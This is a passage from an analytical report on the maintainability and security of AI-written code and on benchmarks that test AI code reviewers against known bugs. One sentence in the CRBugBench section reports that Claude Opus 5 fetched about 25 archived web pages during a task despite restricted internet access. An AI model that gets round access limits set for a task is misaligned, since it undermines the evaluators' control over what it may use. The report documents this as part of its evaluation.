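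Asking for better code helped only at the start. Prompts that stressed quality reduced initial verbosity by up to 34.8% and initial erosion by up to 62.3% (the paper's abstract gives "up to a third" for both). Code quality then declined at the same rate as before, by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

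If erosion rises by 1.3 points per checkpoint, a prompt that cuts initial erosion from 0.6 to 0.4 would keep it below 0.6 for about 15 checkpoints. None of the benchmark's problems has more than eight checkpoints, so code written with a good prompt would still be well below 0.6 at the end. Software that a company keeps for ten years goes through far more than 15 rounds of new features. It is unknown whether erosion would keep rising at the same rate for that long, and a team could interrupt the rise by having an agent reorganise the code from time to time.

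#### Whether newer models write cleaner code

OpenAI's models improved a great deal from one version to the next, while Anthropic's did not.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
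| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi followed the same pattern as Claude. Version K2.6 passed more than twice as many checkpoints as K2.5, but its code was slightly more eroded. Models can evidently get better at passing tests without writing tidier code. The OpenAI results give good reason to doubt that erosion is inherent in AI-written code, though even GPT-5.5's code was probably more eroded than human code. The average erosion across the 15 models is about 0.69, so a model-to-human ratio of 2.0 implies roughly 0.34 for the human projects, and GPT-5.5 would still be about 40% above that.

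These models are no longer the newest. Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that by October 2026, GitHub was comparing its own product with Claude Opus 5.5. Later models could already match human projects on erosion if they continued OpenAI's trend, but the gap would not have narrowed if they followed Claude's and Kimi's.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when real teams start using AI, which benchmarks can't show because they involve no human developers. It matched roughly 800 open-source GitHub projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, in 2024 or early 2025 with about 1,400 similar projects that showed no sign of using it.

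Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If, for example, adopting projects went from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,800 while the matched projects went from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect of adoption would be 600 lines, because the adopters would presumably have gained 200 anyway. This removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups and of anything that affected both at once, such as a busy season. The method assumes that, without Cursor, the adopters would have changed by the same amount as the matched projects.

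In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this advantage was gone after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which examines code for likely problems without running it, rose by about 30%, and code complexity rose by about 41%. Both of these increases lasted. Projects with more warnings and more complexity later slowed down, which could explain why the early speed didn't last.

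The burst of new code was over within two months, but anyone who reviewed or tested those projects afterwards had a more complicated codebase to check. Part of the 41% rise in complexity reflects size, since a project that gains code also gains decision points. That kind of complexity means there is more code to check, though each line is no harder to check.

The timing of adoption is the main weakness in the design. A team may install Cursor because it is about to start a period of heavy development, which would then account for some of the first month's burst and some of the complexity that followed. Matching projects on past activity doesn't control for such plans. However, some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools that left no trace, which would make the measured effects too small. The models also dated from 2024 and early 2025, when METR's time horizon was still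 under an hour.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to more autonomous coding agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* Speed rose substantially only in projects that hadn't visibly used AI before, but warnings and complexity rose in projects with and without visible earlier use. The two studies share authors and methods, so they could share mistakes, but the later result makes it less likely that the added complexity was specific to one product.

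## Defect rates in AI-written code

The earlier estimates of how much recall must rise assumed that defects per change stayed constant. Researchers have tested that assumption for security flaws, logic errors and maintainability problems such as tangled or duplicated code. Maintainability problems aren't strictly defects, because the program may still work, but they make later bugs more likely and harder to find.

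### Early studies of people using assistants

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, set participants security-related programming tasks and gave some of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure, and people have less reason to review code they trust.

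Other early results were milder. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than those without one. It also cites a 2023 repeat of an earlier GitHub Copilot test, in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a study in which 44 professional developers completed security tasks both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the harder tasks. But nobody wrote a fully secure solution either way, even though they had been told that security would be evaluated, so the share of fully secure solutions couldn't show whether Copilot made security better or worse. The result also shows that a high rate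 of flaws in AI-written code is hard to interpret without the human rate on the same tasks.

### Three tools that disagree about the same programs

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, made that comparison for C++, a language in which a small slip can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. They collected 1,695 human solutions to 851 programming-contest problems and had three AI models write 7,223 more. They ran the programs on the contests' public tests where there were any, and also applied three kinds of tool that look for unsafe behaviour:

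- Static analysers read the code without running it.
- Sanitizers watch a program as it runs on the test inputs and report any illegal memory access or arithmetic.
- A bounded model checker called ESBMC searches mathematically for any input that would cause a violation, but follows each loop for only ten rounds.

The researchers reported the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a violation are the share of programs that have one, divided by the share that don't. A ratio above 1 means the AI code did worse. An odds ratio of 2.15 would raise a 4.3% violation rate to about 8.8%.

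| Tool | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| ESBMC | 56.9% | 60.1% | 0.75 |
| Static analyser (cppcheck) | 38.3% | 45.1% | 0.68 |

The sanitizer ratio adjusts for the AI programs' lower pass rate on the tests, and the static-analysis ratio adjusts for program length. Length predicted static warnings far better than authorship did. The raw rates of static warnings were about the same for AI and human code, but among programs of the same length, AI code was less likely to get a warning.

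Two of the AI-written programs show how the tools can disagree. One subtracts 1 from a number the user enters. ESBMC found that this fails if the user enters the lowest number the computer can store, but no public test includes such an input, so the sanitizers did not detect the failure. The other program counts the rounds of a loop. On large inputs, the loop runs more than two billion times and the counter overflows. The sanitizers detected this on three of eight tests. ESBMC stopped after ten rounds and found no violation.

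Contest problems usually limit the allowed inputs, so a contestant has no reason to guard against the lowest possible number. ESBMC checks programs without those limits. Integer overflow accounted for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs it flagged, and many of these failures probably can't happen on a permitted input. ESBMC also reached a verdict on 58.9% of the human programs but only 33–39% of each model's, so its ratio compares two differently selected groups. The sanitizer result is better evidence about ordinary use, because each violation happened on a test input. ESBMC's findings would matter more for software that accepts input from attackers.

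The tools rarely flagged the same programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, with 120 in common. Running both would catch many more problems than either alone, though ESBMC couldn't analyse or finish most of the programs that only the sanitizers flagged.

The odds ratio of 2.15 is also less alarming than it looks. The human programs were solutions that the contests had accepted, so people had already debugged them, whereas the AI programs were first drafts by models that couldn't run their own code. Among the tested programs, 19% of the AI ones passed every test, compared with 75% of the human ones. A team would normally reject code that fails its tests, so the programs that passed are closer to what a project would merge. Among those, the sanitizers found violations in 1.8% of the AI programs (14 of 764) and 3.6% of the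 human ones (27 of 748). These counts are small, though, and the AI successes may come from easier problems.

The models were also old and fairly small. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B came out between November 2024 and March 2025, and none was among the best models even then. Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about leading models.

### CodeRabbit's count of issues in pull requests

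In *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, examined 470 pull requests to open-source projects, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. It found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group and 6.45 in the other. The severity figures below come from Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*.

| Issues per 100 pull requests | Human | AI co-authored | Ratio |
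|---|---|---|---|
| All | 645 | 1,083 | 1.7 |
| Critical | 240 | 341 | 1.4 |
| Major | 257 | 447 | 1.7 |

Logic and correctness issues were about 75% more common in the AI group, security issues about 50% more common, and readability issues more than three times as common. People made more spelling mistakes and wrote code that was slightly harder to test.

CodeRabbit used its own tool to find the issues, and its report recommends buying an AI reviewer. The counts look too high. They imply that the average human pull request contains 2.4 critical problems, which is hard to believe for working open-source projects. The tool probably raises many false alarms or applies the label "critical" too loosely. The ratio could still be about right if these errors affect AI and human pull requests equally, but not if the tool is more likely to flag habits typical of AI.

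CodeRabbit also had to guess which code was AI-written. It counted every pull request without signs of AI as human-written, so the human group probably included some AI-written code. If AI-written code does have more issues, this would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

Size could bias the result the other way. The company counted issues per pull request, so if the AI changes were 1.7 times as long, the two groups would have the same number of issues per line. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), which reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and also covers related research, cites two studies that give some reason to suspect this. One found that differences between AI agents in the quality of their bug fixes largely disappeared after adjusting for the amount of code changed. The other matched agents' code with comparable human code and found the agents' code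 less likely to contain patterns associated with vulnerabilities (odds ratio 0.63).

A longer pull request with more problems takes more work to review, whatever the number of problems per line. But CodeRabbit's ratio of 1.7 is weak evidence that AI writes worse code than people.

### Veracode's repeated security tests

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, has run the same security test on AI models four times since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of vulnerability. In each task, the model sees a comment describing what a function should do and writes the function. The comment doesn't mention security, and the function can be written safely or unsafely. Veracode's static analyser then checks the function for that task's kind of vulnerability.

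The average security pass rate rose only from 55% in the first report to 56% in July 2026. The share of code with valid syntax rose from about 50% in 2023 to more than 95%, while the security pass rate stayed between 45% and 55%. New models didn't do much better, so pooling them with older models in the overall average probably hides little recent progress. According to *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), six of the 11 models in the July 2026 round scored between 50% and 53%.

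OpenAI's models have been the main exception. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in October 2025, the highest result Veracode (2025) had recorded. GPT-5.5 led the July 2026 round with 68%. The four-point difference is about three tasks out of 80, which is too small to be good evidence of a decline. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others. Size and specialisation in coding made almost no difference.

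The average covers four kinds of vulnerability, two that models usually avoid and two that they rarely avoid, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

| Vulnerability | What an attacker can do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break the encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | Run commands on the database | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 15% |
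| Log injection | Forge entries in the program's records | 12% |

These four rates average 49%, so Veracode must have calculated its overall rate of 56% differently. A different mix of vulnerabilities would have produced a very different overall rate.

To avoid the first two, a programmer mainly needs to know the modern way of writing a familiar piece of code. Avoiding the other two requires knowing where a piece of text came from and where it will end up. A model that sees only one function may not have that information, and in a real program another function might already have removed anything dangerous from the text. Some of the failures may therefore be harmless in practice. Others resemble the non-local bugs that reviewers also find hard to catch. Veracode tested models on their own, without the tools, repeated attempts and access to surrounding code that a coding agent has.

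### Code that works and code that is secure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test for agents, SusVibes, with 186 tasks from real open-source projects. To make each task, the researchers found a vulnerability that the project had fixed, went back to the version before the fix, and deleted the whole feature that contained the vulnerability. They then asked an agent to write the feature again from a description that didn't mention the vulnerability. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether it is secure.

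One task was to write a password-checking function for Django, a popular tool for building websites. The agent's version gave the right answers, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password, so an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed. The secure version runs a dummy check in that case so that every response takes about the same time.

The table shows results for four models using the same agent software, SWE-agent. The last two columns follow from the first two.

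| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 16.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 11.8% | 36% |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about the same share of that code was secure, so it also produced about twice as many features that worked but were insecure. Gemini 3 Pro also solved harder tasks, which could have lowered its secure share. When Zhao and colleagues compared the models only on tasks that all of them had solved, Gemini 3 Pro did better on security than Gemini 2.5 Pro with SWE-agent but worse on average across three kinds of agent software.

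The researchers chose features that people had originally written insecurely, so the original human code would score zero on security. The benchmark therefore measures how often an agent avoids a mistake that at least one programmer has already made, and its results can't show that AI writes less secure code than people do.

#### Results for models from October 2026

Kadam also tested thirteen models current in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. On SusVibes, every leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. The gap for Claude 4 Sonnet a year earlier was 45 points, although the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

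Code can become safer even if the gap between the functional and security pass rates stays similar. Suppose a new model passes the functional tests on 80% of tasks and the security tests on 40%. Half of its working code would be secure, compared with about a fifth of Claude 4 Sonnet's. But a developer who merged everything that worked would still add 40 insecure features for every 100 requests, almost as many as before. Some features that used to be insecure would now be secure, but the new model would also produce working, insecure code for some tasks that the old model failed.

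On smaller tasks, stronger models did better. In BaxBench, a model writes the server side of a web application and testers then attack it. The three leading closed models wrote applications that worked and resisted the attacks 56–59% of the time, the leading open-weight models 40–52%, and three weaker open models 26–33%. This score would rise even if models got better only at writing code that works, because an application that doesn't work counts as a failure.

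Counts of warnings from static analysis avoid this problem because they include code that doesn't work. Security warnings per thousand lines fell steeply as general coding ability rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across the thirteen models. However, the share of programs with at least one security warning hardly differed. On one set of Python tasks, it was 42.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44.9% for gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker open model, while the counts per thousand lines were 3.40 and 5.14. This may be because Opus 5.5 wrote longer programs, which spread a similar number of warnings over more lines.

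Maintainability followed the same pattern. Stronger models had fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines, and agents that solved more real repository tasks wrote less eroded code on SlopCodeBench. Both correlations were close to −1, but they come from only thirteen models. The three weakest solved 10–18% of the repository tasks, and the other ten solved 55–77%. That gap could account for most of the correlation, so it is weaker evidence that each new version of a leading model improves on the last.

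### How far quality techniques help

Warning a model about likely vulnerabilities makes its code a little more secure. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which kind of vulnerability each task was likely to produce, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the model had to identify the likely vulnerabilities itself, that share was 14.5%, but the share of solutions that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

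Kadam tested ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. The baseline was a simple method called best-of-n, which generates several versions of a program, runs static analysers on them and keeps the one that scores best. Most of the more elaborate techniques, such as asking the model to plan first, criticise its own work or respond to an AI reviewer, did no better on measures that best-of-n didn't use to choose a version. Much of their apparent benefit came from making more calls.

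The biggest reductions in warnings came from an analyser loop, in which the model receives the analyser's warnings and revises its code. The results below are for Claude Opus 5.5, with up to four calls per task for the second and third methods. HumanEval+ is a set of short programming problems.

| Method | Programs with a security warning | Working and secure (BaxBench) | Correct (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|
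| One attempt | 42.7% | 58.5% | 96.4% |
| Best of four | 31.2% | 60.5% | 98.1% |
| Analyser loop | 13.8% | 61.5% | 90.2% |

The loop cut the number of programs with warnings by about two thirds, but the improvement in resistance to real attacks could be due to chance. The drop in correctness may be specific to HumanEval+, whose problems the models have probably seen in training. On contest problems from after July 2026, no technique measurably changed correctness.

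Many teams use static analysis as one of their checks. If an agent has already revised its code until the analyser reports no problems, running the same analyser again before merging will find very little, even though most of the exploitable flaws may remain. The analyser's recall will be lower on that code than on code that hasn't been revised in this way.

Instructing models to write high-quality code in a single call increased maintainability warnings on all four models, by 4 to 7 per thousand lines. Orlanski and colleagues found that similar prompts reduced initial erosion, but they measured complexity in growing programs rather than warnings on short ones.

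Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on one mid-sized model, Gemma 4 31B. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error on the quality it was meant to improve, though about two would be expected to by chance. Another 22 did worse than best-of-n. Of the 29 techniques aimed at security, 23 led to fewer warnings than best-of-n, but only six increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

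### Whether defects per change are falling

AI models now make fewer logic errors on tasks of a given difficulty. In Kadam's tests, the leading closed models solved 75–77% of the repository tasks on the first attempt, and those tasks appeared after the models' training data ended. But people give better models harder tasks, so the average pull request could contain as many logic errors as before, or more. These scores also count only errors that tests detect. Downstream checkers have to deal with the errors that tests miss, and nobody has published a comparable series of measurements for those.

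Stronger models are probably writing more maintainable code per line, though the Claude versions that Orlanski and colleagues tested got slightly worse. Security has improved least. Veracode's average is flat, and on SusVibes the leading models of October 2026 wrote working but insecure features about as often as the best agent of 2025. The share of working code that is insecure has probably fallen, because more of the code now works.

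These trends change how much checkers have to improve. To offset the growth in merged pull requests on GitHub, recall would have had to rise from 50% to 80%, but only to 60% if the number of defects per change had halved. A fall of that size is plausible for some logic errors on routine tasks, but no security test shows a fall close to it.

It is unknown whether the newest models introduce more or fewer defects than people do. Mahmud and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, CodeRabbit's pull requests date from 2025 at the latest, and Kadam tested newer models but had no human control group. A better test would randomly assign real tasks in the same projects to people or current agents, review all the changes the same way, and count the defects found over the following months.

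## Tests of AI reviewers on changes with known bugs

If the number of defects per change hasn't fallen much, checkers have to catch a larger share of defects as output grows. The most informative recent test of that share is CRBugBench (October 2026), in which Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft gave AI reviewers the pull requests that had introduced confirmed bugs.

### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

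Half of the 1,000 public tasks use bugs that human reviewers caught before merging. The researchers gathered 1.4 million review discussions from popular GitHub projects, sampled from each project, and had a language model discard comments about style, naming and other matters that weren't bugs. The AI reviewer gets the version of the code that the human reviewer commented on, which still contains the bug.

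The other half use bugs that people found only after the merge, so the researchers worked backwards from the fix. For example, if a customer complains about paying for delivery on a fifty-dollar order, a developer might change `>` to `>=`. Git records which commit last altered each line, so the researchers look up the line that the fix replaced, find the commit that wrote it, and then find the pull request containing that commit. If someone has reformatted the line in the meantime, Git points to the reformatting instead. A language model therefore checked whether each suspected change had introduced the bug, and rejected more than a third.

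The same method produced 800 more tasks from two very large company codebases.

In each task, the AI reviewer can read any file in the project and run code, but it isn't told that there is a bug to find. It writes a list of findings, ranked by severity. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) decide by majority vote whether any finding describes the known bug. Their verdicts closely matched the researchers' on a sample of 40.

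The researchers also checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real and detectable. If that rate holds across all the bugs, even a perfect reviewer would score about 92.5%. They restricted internet access so that reviewers couldn't look up the later fixes, and an audit found no cheating. However, Claude Opus 5 still fetched about 25 archived web pages during one task.

### Progress between February and July 2026

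The top five findings from Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) included 47.7% of the public bugs. Those from Opus 5 (July) included 71.9%, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. The last three columns of the table give recall within the top five findings.

| Model | Findings per review | Known bug ranked first | Bugs caught before merge | Bugs found after merge | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
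| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36.2% | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 38.8% | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42.3% | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 36.6% | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1 | 36.8% | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% |

The share of bugs missed fell from 52.3% to 28.1% in five months, a factor of almost 1.9. If an AI reviewer were the only check, that would offset an increase in defects by the same factor. Merged pull requests on GitHub grew about 2.5-fold in a year, or about 1.5-fold every five months at a steady rate. A project that always used the latest model could have kept up with that growth, but not with growth like that at Anthropic, where merges rose twelvefold in four months.

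Part of the improvement comes from longer reviews. Opus 4.6 averaged 2.3 findings, so it usually left more than half of its five places empty. The gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 shrinks from 24 percentage points to 6 when only the first finding is counted. The standard instructions told reviewers to report only important problems. Asking Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive list raised its recall from 58.3% to 64.1% and cost about 10% more. Opus 5 with the standard instructions still had higher recall within the top three findings (63.3% against 58.7%), so it is probably also better at recognising bugs.

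CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms, which might have risen along with the number of findings. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, did count them when it tested AI reviewers on 105 of its own past pull requests. The company's production reviewer, which uses one model to spot suspicious areas and another to investigate them, reported three times as many real problems as a single GPT-5.5 reviewer. Its precision was also slightly higher (87.0% against 84.1%, giving severe problems more weight), so longer reviews evidently don't have to be less accurate.

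### What more computing power buys

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, cheap model, caught about 36% of the bugs at its lowest reasoning setting and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. Running several reviews was less cost-efficient. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol merge five independent reviews into one, recall rose by 4.7 points and cost rose by a factor of 5.6. Asking the same model for a more comprehensive review raised recall by 5.3 points and cost slightly less than the original review.

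The broader prompt did not help Opus 5, which already wrote long reviews. Techniques that help one model may therefore add little to the next, so their gains can't simply be added to the gains from future models.

The extra problems a reviewer finds can also be less important. DoorDash pays $3.91 per pull request for its two-stage reviewer, about five times the cost of the single GPT-5.5 reviewer. On critical and high-severity problems combined, the two had almost the same recall, 52.8% and 51.7%. The two-stage reviewer caught more critical problems but fewer high-severity ones, and nearly all of its overall advantage came from medium- or low-severity problems.

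### People and AI together

According to Yang and colleagues, people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and people and Opus 5 together caught 82.1%. The 50% is a result of how they built the benchmark. They chose 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that human reviewers had missed, so people score 50% automatically. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which gives the combined figure:

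0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821

The 64.2% is the more useful number for a team that already has human reviewers. It is the share of bugs Opus 5 would have flagged among those that human reviewers missed and someone later had to fix. Its recall was higher, 79.6%, on bugs that people had caught, so bugs that people miss tend to be harder for the AI too. If their misses were unrelated, Opus 5 would have caught about 71.9% of each group, and the combined figure would have been 86%.

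Removing the human reviewers would also let some bugs through. Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs they had caught, and these make up a tenth of the benchmark.

People seemed better than AI at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. The method may have exaggerated this difference. Users report crashes but can't see tangled code, so maintainability problems probably enter the benchmark mainly through review comments, where people score 100% by definition.

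### Larger and more mixed changes

Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a change relates to the odds of catching its bug, with the other features held constant. The odds ratio for size was 0.591 per standard deviation of the logarithm of the number of changed lines, so each standard deviation corresponds to multiplying the number of lines by a fixed factor. If that factor were four, for example, a change of 800 lines would be one standard deviation larger than a change of 200.

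A reviewer that catches 71.9% of bugs has odds of 0.719/0.281, or 2.56. Multiplying by 0.591 for each standard deviation gives:

| Size of change | Odds of catching the bug | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.56 | 71.9% |
| One standard deviation larger | 1.51 | 60% |
| Two standard deviations larger | 0.89 | 47% |

When changes are two standard deviations larger, Opus 5's recall falls to roughly what Opus 4.6 achieved on the original mix of changes. A team that adopted Opus 5 but let its agents submit changes that much larger could lose all the recall gained over five months of progress.

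These figures are only a rough guide. The odds ratio is an association pooled across all the models, and Opus 5 may be more or less sensitive to size than the others. The 71.9% is an average over changes of every size, not the recall on a typical one. Large changes are also likely to contain more bugs, so a reviewer might fill its list with other real bugs and get no credit because it left out the known one.

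The researchers recommend splitting unrelated changes into separate pull requests. This seems sensible, but they didn't test whether it restores the lost recall, and splitting could hide a bug that arises from how two parts interact.

Several other features mattered:

- Mixed changes, which alter several kinds of file such as source code, tests and settings, had an odds ratio of 0.795. That would lower a recall of 71.9% to about 67%.
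- Pull requests meant to fix a bug had an odds ratio of 0.521 for catching any new bug they introduced. Reviewers may concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks.
- Severe bugs were easier to catch than minor ones, with an odds ratio of 1.906.

The size of the whole codebase had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the size of the change. If that is right, reviewers won't necessarily get worse as agents add to a project, as long as individual changes stay small. But the result doesn't rule out a modest effect, and most of the public projects are far smaller than the company codebases.

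*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much steeper decline with size. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1, a score that is high only when both precision and recall are high, fell from 0.657 on changes of fewer than 10 lines to 0.043 on changes of more than 150. But the small changes contained simple bugs that the researchers had planted, while the large ones were real bug fixes. A program made the answer key for the large changes by counting every section that the fix altered as a bug. The same model scored 0.364 on a separate set of real pull requests with an answer key written by people, so the poor answer key for the large changes probably explains much of the decline.

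### Bugs outside the diff

The odds of catching a bug were 2.621 times as high when the diff alone was enough to reveal it. If that ratio holds for Opus 5, its overall recall of 71.9% would break down to about 82% for those bugs and 63% for the rest, which make up more than half of the total.

Reviewers did worse on the two company codebases, where recall fell by up to 25.5%. Only a small part of the drop comes from the diff revealing fewer of the bugs there. If recall for visible and non-visible bugs stayed at the rates given above, moving from the public mix of bugs (46.1% visible) to the company mix (22.8%) would lower overall recall only from 71.9% to about 68%. Yang and colleagues likewise found that visibility explained 20% of the gap. Much of the rest may come from the models' lack of specialised knowledge. The company codebases also average more than 100,000 source files each, compared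 with about 3,000 for the public projects.

The models may also have seen some of the public bugs and their fixes during training, which would inflate the public scores. But newer models also improved on the private code, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

The six largest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and produced a finding about that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. The reviewers spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only 8% of their steps. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the pull request description. Running the code on a suitable input might have exposed the error.

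### When extra context makes reviews worse

Many bugs depend on code outside the diff, but in *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), all eight models tested had lower overall scores when given the most context than when given the least. Each model reviewed 100 pull requests in three forms. The shortest contained the diff and a brief summary, the next added related code, and the longest also added outlines of the tests. Kumar scored the reviews against the original human reviewers' comments. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score fell from 0.190 to 0.122, and its score more than halved on issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, where the added context should have helped most.

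Kumar attributes this to attention dilution: models have trouble focusing on the changed lines when other code surrounds them. If so, only about 500 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to cause it, since the shortest form had 2,000 tokens and the longest about 2,500.

Lack of space could also explain the result. Kumar aimed to devote about 40% of the material to the diff, or around 1,000 tokens in the longest form. The average pull request in the full dataset changed nine files and about 280 lines, and a diff of that size would often need more tokens. If the added material pushed out parts of the diff, the models saw less of the change they were supposed to review.

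The scoring may also have contributed. The overall score combines recall with precision and other qualities, so it can fall even if a model catches as many known issues. A model given more code might report real problems that the human reviewers did not raise, which would lower its precision.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of context depends on the model. Adding code chosen by a simple text search lowered the F1 score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 14.5% to 10.0% but raised that of DeepSeek V3.2 from 9.7% to 15.6%. When Sonnet explored the project as an agent, its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but it made about 95% fewer comments and its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%.

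Both studies used older models than the best ones in CRBugBench, where agents choose which files to open. Poorly chosen context can clearly make a review worse, but these studies are weak evidence that current agents would do better if they saw only the diff.

### Why other tests give lower scores

Given just the diff, the models in SWE-PRBench caught only 21–31% of the issues that people had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced known bugs to the pull requests that introduced them, much as CRBugBench does, and the best AI reviewers they tested caught only about a third of the bugs.

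The gap between this result and Opus 5's 71.9% comes mostly from differences in the models and bugs tested. The strongest models that Pereira and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. The bugs in CR-Bench came from problems that people had reported in existing code, so they should be compared with the CRBugBench bugs that people found after the merge. GPT-5 mini caught 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench and 33.4% of those in that half of CRBugBench. The scores are this close partly by luck, because one test gave the model only the diff and the other let it explore the project, but the two benchmarks disagree much less than their best scores suggest.

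Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. Their AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judges its reviewer by whether the comments are helpful could easily overlook how many bugs it misses.

Results also depend on how a benchmark defines a catch. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned human review comments into tests. A coding agent revised the code based on each AI review, and the review counted as a success only if the revised code passed the tests. Together, four reviewing tools succeeded on about 40% of the tasks. In one task, a human reviewer wanted to replace a text field that had a length limit with one that didn't. Claude Code flagged the limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed. CRBugBench would probably have counted this as a catch,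 because its judges check only whether a finding describes the problem.

### Models released since July

Nobody appears to have published CRBugBench or SWE-PRBench results for models released since September 2026. The closest evidence comes from CodeRabbit, which sells AI reviews. Its *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) reports that Astra caught about 4% more known bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol and 22% more than Claude Opus 5. On harder reviews involving several files, Astra's lead grew to 20% and 33%, respectively.

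Those figures imply that Sol caught about 17% more bugs than Opus 5, whereas Opus 5 caught 25% more than Sol in CRBugBench. CodeRabbit counts only findings that a developer can act on, which could penalise a model that writes long, loosely worded reviews. The conflicting results are a reason to distrust small differences between models on any one benchmark. Still, Astra's larger lead on the harder reviews suggests that newer models are getting better at catching bugs that span several files, where reviewers have the most room to improve.

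### Bugs that nobody has reported

CRBugBench leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, and there may be many of them. For AACR-Bench, Zhang and colleagues collected the issues that human reviewers had raised on 200 pull requests, then had six AI models look for more and asked experienced engineers to verify the results. The final list had 1,505 issues, only 391 of which came from the original reviewers. Not all of the additions are bugs, but human comments evidently leave out much of what is wrong with a change.

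CRBugBench could overstate or understate AI reviewers' recall on bugs that people overlook. AI reviewers had lower recall on bugs that had got past human review, so they might do even worse on bugs that nobody has noticed. But the extra issues in AACR-Bench show that AI can find many problems that people don't mention.

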